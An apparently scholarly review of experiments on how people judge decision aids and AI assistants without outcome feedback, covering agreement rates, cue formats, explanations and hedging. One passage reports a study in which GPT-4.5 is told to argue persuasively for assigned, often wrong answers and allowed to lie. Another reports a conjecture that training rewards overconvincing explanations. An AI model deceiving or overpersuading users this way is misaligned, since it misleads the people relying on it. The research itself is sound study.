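In ordinary use, people often don't find out whether an aid was right. A college that follows a program's advice to reject an applicant will not see how that applicant would have done. People can still see whether the aid agrees with them, and they may treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

It is a poor substitute. Take a choice between two options, and let *p* be the person's accuracy and *a* the aid's, with independent errors. The two agree when both are right, which has probability *pa*, and also when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

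agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 66 per cent of cases with two possible answers (63 per cent where both are right and 3 per cent where both are wrong). A person who took that figure for the aid's accuracy would underestimate it by 24 percentage points, because they would count many of their own errors as the aid's.

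The size of the underestimate is (1 − p)(2a − 1), where p is the person's accuracy and a is the aid's. Unless the person never makes a mistake, the underestimate is above zero for every aid that does better than chance, and it grows as the aid improves. Agreement also rises more slowly than the aid's accuracy. For someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, it rises by only 0.4 points for each point of improvement in the aid, from 50 per cent with an aid that guesses to 70 per cent with a perfect one.

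People who know their own accuracy can correct for this by turning the formula round:

a = (agreement − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With the figures above, the estimate is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, which is correct. But dividing by 0.4 also magnifies chance variation in the agreement rate. This person would need about 16 times as many cases to estimate the aid's accuracy as precisely as they could with feedback.

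People can recover some of the lost precision by taking account of how confident they are in each case. Suppose a person who is right 70 per cent of the time feels sure on half the cases, and is right on 90 per cent of those, but guesses on the other half. On the guesses, agreement with the aid is 50 per cent however accurate the aid is, so those cases carry no information about its accuracy. On the confident cases, agreement with a 90 per cent aid is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and it rises by 0.8 points for each point of improvement in the aid. Using only the confident half gives an estimate as precise as the person would get from three times the full number of cases without sorting them.

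The method has two weak points. First, the cases people feel confident about tend to be easy, and the aid may also do better on those. If easy and hard cases are equally common, an aid that is right on 98 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but someone who judges it by the easy cases would estimate 98 per cent. Second, the method assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every case and the aid looks perfect.

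Missing feedback does not by itself lead people to overestimate an aid, so it does not fully explain the apparent conflict between experiments with feedback and studies of language models. If people judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, and its errors are independent of theirs, they should underestimate its accuracy, and more so the more accurate it is. The overestimation found with language models must have a further cause, such as errors that users and models share, or questions on which users have no opinion to compare with the model's answer.

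An experiment on changing accuracy shows how hard it is to judge an aid without feedback. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people online to decide whether blue or orange squares were more common in a patchwork split 51 to 49. An aid gave its recommendation, the picture then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant chose. Participants saw 300 pictures in six blocks and rated their trust after every ten. For 45 of them, the aid's accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent in steps of 10 points; for the other 53, it rose from 50 to 100. The cover story included a warning that accuracy might vary from place to place, but participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

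Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid was improving trusted it less even as it became perfect, but their own accuracy rose with the aid's, so they must have been following it at least some of the time. Rittenberg and colleagues then tested another 49 people with an aid whose accuracy started at 70 per cent and reached 100 by the fourth block. This time trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. They interpret this to mean that trust is hard to rebuild after a very poor start, and they advise designers to wait until an aid is right about 70 per cent of the time before introducing it.

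That may be good advice, but the agreement formula suggests that people might not have noticed the aid improving. If they could judge such pictures correctly 60 per cent of the time, their agreement with the aid would have risen only from 50 to 60 per cent over 300 pictures while the aid went from useless to perfect. In the first block, people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it *less* than people with the 50 per cent aid trusted theirs, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. The formula does not explain why trust rose in the later group, and people's judgements were not independent of the aid's, because they saw its recommendation before the picture. It would also be safer to compare the two starting points within one experiment, because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70 per cent group separately instead of assigning people to the two groups at random.

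Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Participants read about someone who had been on a speed date, predicted whether that person wanted to meet their date again, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. Lu and Yin used a pilot study with 315 people to identify cases on which people felt confident and what most of them would predict. In the first 20 cases, all chosen from this set, the model agreed with the majority 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the time. Participants received no feedback. On the next ten cases, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often before.

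In another of their experiments, people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. From then on they relied on it mostly according to that figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer made a difference. These experiments measured how much people relied on the model, so they do not show what accuracy people would have estimated if asked.

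Lu and Yin also varied how confident people were on the cases where they and the model disagreed. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model if their agreements with it had also come mostly on such cases. It had no effect if their agreements had come mostly on cases they were unsure about. Yet if a person's confidence is justified, a disagreement on a case they feel sure about should count against the model in both groups. Confidence was not always justified, since most people in Lu and Yin's pilot study were sure of the same wrong answer on some cases. On those cases, people would trust a model more if it had learned the same misconception than if it gave the correct answer.

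## Experiments that change the form of the aid's cues

Each aid in the experiments above gave its output in one fixed form, such as a ship's class or a choice between two pictures. The same output could appear as a number, a phrase such as "very likely", a coloured bar or an arrow pointing at the suspicious object. If people judge an aid purely on its record, the display shouldn't affect how accurate they think it is. But a vivid or fluent display might make an aid seem better than it is, so designers could cause overtrust without changing the aid itself.

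To isolate the effect of a cue's form, an experiment needs to present the same information in two displays and ask participants how accurate the aid is with each. Very few experiments do both. Many change the information along with the form, for instance by showing one group where a target is and another group what it looks like. Most record only whether people follow the aid or how much they say they trust it.

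### What people estimate

In their drone experiment, Du and colleagues gave groups of students different figures about the same threat detector and asked each student how reliable they thought it was. They did not report the answers, which they considered less relevant to their purpose. The answers would have shown whether students who read "74 per cent" formed a different belief about the detector from students who read that its hit rate was 87 per cent.

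*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model recommended whether to classify the person in an image as over or under 21. In a survey afterwards, participants in two experimental conditions estimated, in percentage points, how often each recommendation was right.

| Recommendation | True accuracy | Mean estimate, one condition | Mean estimate, other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
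| Over 21 | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| Under 21 | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

On average, participants in both conditions underestimated how often each recommendation was right, by 2 and 8 points for "over 21" and by 18 and 22 points for "under 21". They also wrongly thought "over 21" was the more reliable recommendation. The two conditions differed by 4 to 6 points, less than the 7 to 9 points between two outputs of the same model. This pattern could arise if participants wrongly assumed that most of the images showed someone over 21, because they would then expect that recommendation to be right more often.

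Other experiments asked people for ratings, which depend on the wording of the question. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated an AI system as more reliable after seeing visual explanations of its output (p = 0.005), but their ratings of its accuracy (p = 0.272) and their trust in it hardly changed. Reliability and accuracy are hard to separate when engineers describe a classifier, but participants evidently treated them as different. A researcher who had asked only about reliability would have concluded that the explanations raised people's belief in the aid.

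Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, compared text with diagrams more directly. Participants managed a simulated city, adding hospitals, housing and businesses to keep its population healthy, while an aid made suggestions. Some saw the aid's step-by-step procedure as text, some saw it as a diagram and some did not see it. Seeing the procedure in either form affected people's trust ratings, so the effect seems to have come from its content.

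In theory, the form of a cue should matter less as people gain experience. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which people look for a red circle in an aerial image. They can take an instant pointer from an automated assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time, or wait five seconds for one from a human commander who is always right. Before choosing, they may see how old the assistant's data are and how many sensors supplied them, either as text or as a graphic. Lebiere and colleagues assume that people remember each case's cues, choice and outcome together, and judge a new case by recalling similar ones. If so, people learn what a cue means from the outcomes that followed it. Text and graphics should then lead to the same belief, unless people misread one of them or it makes different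 cases look alike. Lebiere and colleagues warn, however, that people may misinterpret unfamiliar cues.

### One signal in five formats

Bartlett and McCarley ran the most thorough comparison of formats. In the three experiments of *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), participants judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or orange dots, either alone or with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The aid always named a colour and indicated how strong its evidence was. In the first two experiments, it did so with a raw signal value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it used a verbal expression of confidence, either by itself or combined with a position in space.

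A *likelihood ratio* states how many times more probable the aid's evidence would be if its verdict were right than if it were wrong. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, with blue and orange equally common, an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time has a d′ of 2.95. The likelihood ratio then follows from the raw signal *x*, measured in standard deviations from the cutoff:

likelihood ratio = e^(d′x)

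chance that the verdict is right = ratio / (ratio + 1)

Each row of the next table therefore expresses a single fact in three ways.

| Raw signal | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 84 to 1 | 99% |

The formats are mathematically equivalent, but some are easier to use than others. Suppose a person's own impression favours blue by 4 to 1, and the aid's errors are independent of the person's, so the two ratios can be combined by division. If the aid favours orange by 19 to 1, orange wins by nearly 5 to 1. If the aid favours orange by only 2 to 1, blue wins by 2 to 1 and the person should overrule the aid. This calculation is easy with a likelihood ratio, but a raw signal has to be converted first. Someone who sees only the aid's verdict, and knows that it is right 93 per cent of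 the time, has to treat every verdict as 13 to 1 and would follow the aid in both cases.

Participants' aided sensitivity was about the same with every format, and it fell far below the statistical ideal each time. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve people's use of such an aid, though small effects remain possible.

Earlier experiments with the same task suggest why. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) reports that people did about equally well whether a 93 per cent reliable aid gave them bare verdicts or graded ones. If people make little use of the strength of the aid's evidence, the way the display shows that strength can't matter much.

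Showing the strength of the evidence may also have offered little benefit. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time alone would be right 93.5 per cent of the time with ideal use of this aid's bare verdicts and 95.1 per cent with ideal use of its graded ones, which is less than two points higher. Still, participants were so far from ideal use that a format could have helped simply by getting them to follow the aid more often, but none did.

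These experiments measured participants' performance and inferred from it how much they depended on the aid. Participants might have thought the aid was more accurate when it gave numbers than when it gave words, but still combined its advice with their own impressions equally badly either way.

### Which number, and which words

Du and colleagues varied which fact the display expressed, rather than its format. With the weaker detector, this had a large effect on how students responded to silence. The difference between the groups was smaller, but still present, with the better detector, for which 97 per cent of silences were correct. Students who knew the predictive values left the photographs unchecked after 91 per cent of silences, compared with 80 per cent for those who knew the overall accuracy and 60 per cent for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates.

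These differences are hard to attribute to ignorance or lack of feedback. Du and colleagues made sure that every student could calculate the relevant figure from an example, kept it on the screen throughout, and told students after every trial whether their detection had been correct. Fifty trials of feedback did not eliminate the effect of the number displayed, which counts against the idea that experience soon makes the form of information irrelevant. However, the aid was wrong in only one of every 32 silences, so the students had little experience of that error.

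The choice of number also affected students' scores. They could earn up to 10 points per trial for steering and 5 for detection. With the weaker detector, students who knew the predictive values averaged 11.0 points, compared with 9.9 for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Almost all of the difference came from steering points lost to unnecessary checks.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of dependence, so that when 92 per cent of silences are right, people should leave 92 per cent of them unchecked. This can't be quite right, because a student who can't tell which silences are wrong should check either all of them or none, depending on whether a check gains more points on average than it loses. A missed threat lost a student at most 5 points, so checking a silence from the weaker detector gained at most about 0.4 points on average, probably less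 than the student lost by interrupting the steering. The students who knew the predictive values behaved more sensibly than the others because they came closer to never checking.

Du and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had people look for soldiers in 200 photographs with an aid, then told half of them how many errors it had made. Those who were told rated the aid's performance more favourably. This would be expected if people relying on memory underestimated the aid, though the ratings don't measure by how much.

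Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that format affected dependence, which is the clearest exception to Bartlett and McCarley's result. Their participants had to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones with an aid that displayed the chance that its identification was right. The display was either a pie chart or a random mesh, and it was either integrated with the rest of the picture or separate from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and told the soldiers apart better, with the mesh and with the integrated display. People can see an integrated display without looking away from the target, so they may have noticed the information more often. That can't fully explain the benefit, because Fletcher and colleagues drew rings on simulated sonar images to show how likely each return was to be a target, and the rings did not seem to help people tell targets from noise.

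A designer can also describe the same reliability as "right 75 per cent of the time" or "wrong 25 per cent of the time". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often respond more strongly to the negative version of a message. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, expected this effect to be strong in automated driving, where the negative version makes people think of a collision.

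Thirty people, nearly all students, rode in a simulated self-driving car through fog for about a minute towards a junction. The system then reported whether it had detected a moving obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. The participant had about seven seconds to decide. The system was right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, with ten people at each level. Each person made 16 trips. Before each trip, a screen described the system's reliability, in positive terms for half the trips and in negative terms for the other half.

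People trusted the more reliable systems more but were less aware of what was happening on the road when using them. Trust also depended on the type of event at the junction. In their summary, Li and colleagues report no effect of wording, but the design was unlikely to detect one. Anyone who reads "75 per cent right" before one trip and "25 per cent wrong" before the next can see that they match. Ten people per level is also a small sample. A fairer test would give each person only one version. Because the experiment measured trust, it does not show whether negative wording lowers people's estimates of accuracy.

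### What an AI assistant displays

Besides a verdict, AI assistants can display the sources they used, an argument, a heatmap or the probability of each possible answer. Some experiments compared these additions with confidence scores and verbal hedges, which the next section covers.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. There were ten groups of about 72 people. Nine saw different parts of this output and one worked without help. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5 per cent of these, and unaided people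 did better.

People who saw only the search results and the selected evidence made the best use of the fact-checker. When its hidden verdict was right, they were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the verdict was right. But they did reliably worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the summary and evidence could be misleading did not prevent this.

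A verdict alone did less harm than a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score. It raised accuracy when it was right, and the drop in accuracy when it was wrong was not statistically significant, though the smallest p-value in the set that Jain and colleagues report together with this one was just above 0.05. Another group of participants saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". These neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them.

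The evidence display leaves out the verdict, so this result doesn't prove that evidence is a better form for the same message. The verdict was wrong on about two in five of these sentences, and raters who never saw it couldn't defer to it. The quotations may also have been sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. Nobody asked the raters how accurate they thought the fact-checker was, so the results concern only dependence. In a later round, the evidence no longer gave a reliable benefit, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. By then the pool of raters had had more practice, and unaided raters were more accurate.

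Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it supports. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their answer after each. The experimenters told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time.

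| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The confidence ratings were about people's own final answers, so they don't show that the explanation raised belief in the aid. People who had been told "76 per cent" might have continued to believe that figure.

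In a second experiment, 100 people, 20 per condition, each solved ten such puzzles. The experimenters chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. For the two displays that differed most, the table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong.

| Display | Agreed with a correct answer | Recovered from a wrong one |
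|---|---|---|
| Answer with a written explanation from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Answer with a probability for every option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

The difference in recovery across all four AI displays fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), although it looks large, and overall accuracy was similar with all of them. The displays also gave different information. A list of probabilities shows which answer came second, which helps someone who doubts the first. The written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities and heatmaps came from DCNet, so the wrong answers may have differed in how plausible they looked.

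Written explanations did much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The experiment had 80 participants, and all the AI answers came from ChatGPT-5, again with six right and four wrong. People who saw the model's explanation agreed with 89.2 per cent of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 62.5 and 27.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer. The explanation raised overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, above the 60 per cent that the AI achieved alone. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be an error, but the difference in accuracy is large.

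The explanations of the logic questions helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, whereas a display that only made the AI seem more accurate would have increased agreement with both. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the displays. Perhaps the explanations helped because readers can check a logical argument against the question line by line. Readers can't check a fact-checker's summary of a web page this way without opening the page, and a paragraph about shapes is hard to compare with a picture. This is a guess from three tasks, but it would also explain why explanations misled people in fact-checking and made little difference to accuracy in visual puzzles.

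### Arrows, maps and realistic scenery

A user can check a well-made arrow only by looking at the object it points at. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had students search for a target among 48 small toy-block models spread around a room. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then looked for it through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene. In some trials, the headset displayed an arrow that kept pointing at the target as the student's head turned. Other trials used a small map of the room with the target highlighted, an icon picturing the target, or no cue.

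When students search without a cue, they look at about half of the objects on average before they find the right one. Warden and colleagues estimate that each comparison takes about 0.4 seconds, so 24 comparisons take about 10 seconds. An arrow removes nearly all of these comparisons, and it did save students about 10 seconds. The icon made students slower than they were with no cue, but more accurate.

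For 28 of the students, the cue was wrong on two of the twelve trials with each display, and the experimenters had warned them that it might not be perfectly reliable. On those trials, a look-alike replaced the target in the room. It differed from the target in two features, such as a colour and a shape, and the arrow and the map marked it. The correct response was to select a special block that meant "not present". With the arrow, students were right on 89 per cent of trials when the cue was right and 13 per cent when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80 and 43 per cent.

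Warden and colleagues conclude that a more compelling cue leads people to follow it without enough checking. They asked students which cue was easiest, hardest, most helpful and least helpful, but not how accurate each cue was, so the finding is about dependence on the cues. There are also two reasons to doubt that the arrow worked by making people overestimate its accuracy.

The icon and the arrow did not carry the same information. When the cue was wrong, the icon still showed the true target, so students could compare the picture with the look-alike. Students with the arrow had to compare the look-alike with a memory several seconds old. The map is a better comparison for the arrow because it also conveyed location, but less immersively. If immersion caused the errors, students should have made fewer with the map, but they did almost exactly as badly as with the arrow.

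Someone can also follow a wrong arrow while having an accurate belief about its reliability. A person who knew that the arrow was right 83 per cent of the time, and could not tell the target from the look-alike, would do best to follow it every time. This perfectly calibrated person would then be wrong on every trial with a wrong cue. Averaged over all twelve trials, students were right about 76 per cent of the time with the arrow and 74 per cent with the icon, so the arrow did not lower their overall accuracy, and it saved a good deal of time. If their behaviour stayed the same at other levels of reliability, the icon would give better accuracy only when the cue was right less than about 77 per cent of the time. However, a soldier or a radiologist may care far more about the rare wrong cue than about average accuracy.

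Experiments on realism support the same conclusion. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in terrain that looked more or less realistic. The display cued some of the targets, and these cues were correct either always or 75 per cent of the time. More realistic terrain made participants rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. People may find a cue more credible because the whole display looks authentic.

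In a dissertation on the same subject, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that realism had no direct influence on trust in the display. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes. People who can't see the target well have good reason to depend more on a cue, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

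The cues captured attention and helped people find the targets they were expecting, but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones, an effect known as *attentional tunnelling*. The effect was weaker when the cues were less reliable, apparently because people who had seen a cue fail looked around more. This suggests that people's belief in the cues plays some part in the effect.

On this evidence, the form of a cue matters mainly when it changes where people look or how easily they can check the cue, and there is little sign that a compelling form raises their belief in the aid. But the evidence on belief is mostly trust ratings, which did not reflect large differences in behaviour in Du and colleagues' experiment. A better test would use an arrow and a map that are wrong equally often, ask people to estimate how accurate each one is, and place a few unexpected targets in the scene.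 If a compelling cue raises belief, people should rate the arrow as more accurate. If it only captures attention, they should rate the two as equally accurate but miss more of the unexpected targets when they use the arrow.

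## Stated confidence and fluent language in AI assistants

Designers choose how an arrow or a pie chart looks, but a language assistant writes new text for each question. That text contains both the answer and most of the clues to how far a reader should believe it.

Users also find it hard to check an assistant's answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly consult these assistants about things they don't already know. They may find out whether an answer was right only months later, as with financial or career advice, or never. An assistant's accuracy also varies from question to question, so knowing its average accuracy is of limited use.

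Current models fail on many factual questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the highest accuracy in September 2026 was 67 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The test also measures hallucination, the tendency to present false answers as true. The models with the three lowest hallucination rates (1, 12 and 13 per cent) were not among those with the highest accuracy.

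### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal estimate of the chance that its answer was right with the estimate of people who had read the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the internal estimate was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For short-answer questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users normally don't see either number.

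Steyvers and colleagues chose 350 multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and another 350 for Google's PaLM2 from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level. They tested a version of GPT-4o on 336 trivia questions. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its default explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

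To score both sets of estimates, the researchers used two measures. The *expected calibration error* sorts estimates into bins, such as all those between 80 and 90 per cent, and compares each bin with what happened:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of estimates in the bin) × |mean estimate − share of answers that were right|

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

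| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached readers. Readers' calibration error was much larger than the models'. In the experiments with GPT-3.5 it was about 0.29, so readers' estimates missed the actual share of right answers by about 29 percentage points on average. The error was the same whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. For the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people giving high estimates to answers that were right much less often than that.

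The overestimation depends partly on how the researchers picked the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread from low to high model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 55 per cent of its set, PaLM2 on 50 and GPT-4o on 63. Someone with an accurate impression of a chatbot from easier, everyday questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these.

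All three models have since been superseded. If readers' estimates rise only slightly as accuracy rises, a more accurate model could shrink or reverse the overestimation. The readers' poor AUC is a more robust result because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers were right. It could still change if newer models' explanations reveal more, or less, about which answers are weak.

### Longer explanations and matched hedges

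In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations by prompting the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to write at length, briefly or without giving reasons. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. Explanations without reasons were just a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Another 179 people saw a mixture of all nine versions, with the wording unrelated to the model's real confidence.

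With every model, people's estimates were lowest for "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". People also gave higher estimates to long explanations than to short ones, and the lowest to answers with no reasons.

Longer explanations made participants more convinced by the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no difference. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Most participants had little knowledge of the subjects, so they may have had no other cue.

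To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed a subset of the estimates they already had; they did not build an assistant that hedged when it was unsure. They kept only the estimates where the wording was "not sure" and the model's confidence had been low, or the wording was "sure" and its confidence had been high. In this subset, people's calibration error was smaller and their AUC was higher than with the default explanations, for all three models.

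A simulation of this kind could overstate or understate the effect. Steyvers and colleagues tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence on the same data, which makes the result look better, although they report that other cut-offs made little difference. But participants had been through a session in which the hedges were uninformative, and people who used an assistant with meaningful hedges for a month might learn to give them more weight.

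In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves. Matched wording helped them judge whether the model was right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. A reader who doubts the model's answer still has to choose among the other options. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33 per cent of the questions, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those same questions.

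Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures, neither of which they tested, about why a model with useful internal confidence would write explanations that hide it. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and because people prefer detailed explanations, this training may reward text that is more convincing than it should be. The other is that a model that has already written "The answer is C" goes on to argue for C, because that is the most likely text to follow.

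### Confidence that people read into a machine

People may think a machine is confident even if it doesn't produce fluent prose. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, with 506 participants in total, on agents that made choices without using words.

In the first, participants looked at two patches of visual noise and picked the one that hid a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the task and, after each of its choices, rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how confident they thought it had been. The agent was described as "another person" in half the trials and a "robot" in the rest, but the same formulas, fitted to an earlier human participant's data, generated the accuracy and response times of both.

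Participants' ratings varied with the difficulty of the choice, whether it was right and how long it took, but they also credited the machine with more confidence than the person for identical behaviour. The difference persisted when a neural network supplied the behaviour and responded in about a quarter of a second, when the instructions called the agent a "computer algorithm", and when the task was a general-knowledge quiz. It shrank when the agents had to categorise emotions, a more subjective task. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' ability, and they conclude that such beliefs are the underlying cause of the illusion.

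These ratings measure how sure the agent seemed, not how accurate people thought it was, and an observer can consider a robot both very sure of itself and wrong. In the last experiment, though, people who expected a machine to be accurate also saw it as confident. If the same holds for text, a plain sentence will sound more certain from a chatbot than from a colleague, and a chatbot would have to hedge more heavily to create the same doubt. These experiments did not test this, since participants read no chatbot prose.

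### Assistants that are always wrong

People's strong expectations of a machine should weaken once they see it fail. Jones and colleagues tested how much this happens in conversation, where an assistant can still argue for its answers when they are wrong.

In their first two experiments, students answered 30 tricky two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They got 49 per cent right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The fifth was a question the student had felt very unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's original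 answer. The main outcome was how many students switched.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. At the end, students in both experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how often the advisor had said incorrect things.

| | Right on the first four | Right on two of four | Wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: switched on the fifth question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
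| With feedback: rated frequency of errors | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback: switched on the fifth question | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Without feedback: rated frequency of errors | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, students did not rely less on the assistant after four wrong answers in a row. They did rate the always-right assistant as less error-prone than the other two, so they seem to have noticed a difference, but this did not change their behavior. They also could not tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. Even this limited awareness is uncertain, because in the third experiment students without feedback did not reliably rate the always-wrong assistant as more error-prone than the always-right one.

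The students' ratings also differed less between the assistants than the actual error rates did. The fifth answer was wrong for about half the students, so over all five questions the "always right" assistant was wrong about 10 per cent of the time and the "always wrong" one about 90 per cent. If the seven steps of the scale divide the range from 0 to 100 per cent evenly, students with feedback estimated these error rates at 33 and 77 per cent, and students without it at 33 and 50. The slope of estimated against actual error rate is then about 0.55 with feedback and 0.2 without. The conversion is crude, because the students weren't asked for percentages, but on this reading they overestimated a poor assistant and underestimated a good one in the same experiment.

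Among students with feedback, 61 per cent still switched to the assistant's answer after it had just been wrong four times out of four. Whether this was reasonable depends on what they expected at the start. Someone with no expectation would, after four errors, put the chance that the next answer is right at about one in six. Someone whose initial trust was as strong as if they had seen ten earlier answers, nine of them right, would still put it at 9 in 14, or 64 per cent. The students also had another reason to switch, because they had just read a new argument on a question where they were close to guessing.

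The third experiment tested whether students would give up a correct answer they were confident in. The fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to get either a conversation or a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

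| | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, assistant previously right | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, assistant previously wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, assistant previously right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, assistant previously wrong | 48% | 16% |

Conversation was far more persuasive than a hint, and feedback helped students to discount a bad source in both cases. On this measure, Jones and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a track record mattered more in conversation than in hints. The simplest explanation is that people with feedback learn how good a source is much as they would with a warning light, and that the arguments have a separate persuasive effect. Without feedback, the apparent advantage of the assistant that had been wrong (48 against 38 per cent) could be due to chance.

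In a fourth experiment, some of the people recruited online took the assistant's role as advisers. All the decision-makers got feedback. They agreed with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent of the time. On the last question, having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the model's success rate from 55 to 90 per cent, but made no reliable difference for human advisers (51 against 45 per cent). Decision-makers thought that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made errors about equally often, yet only the AI received a higher reliability rating. Perhaps people expect a machine to keep performing as it has so far. Human advisers also often gave bad reasons for right answers, so their record may have looked like luck.

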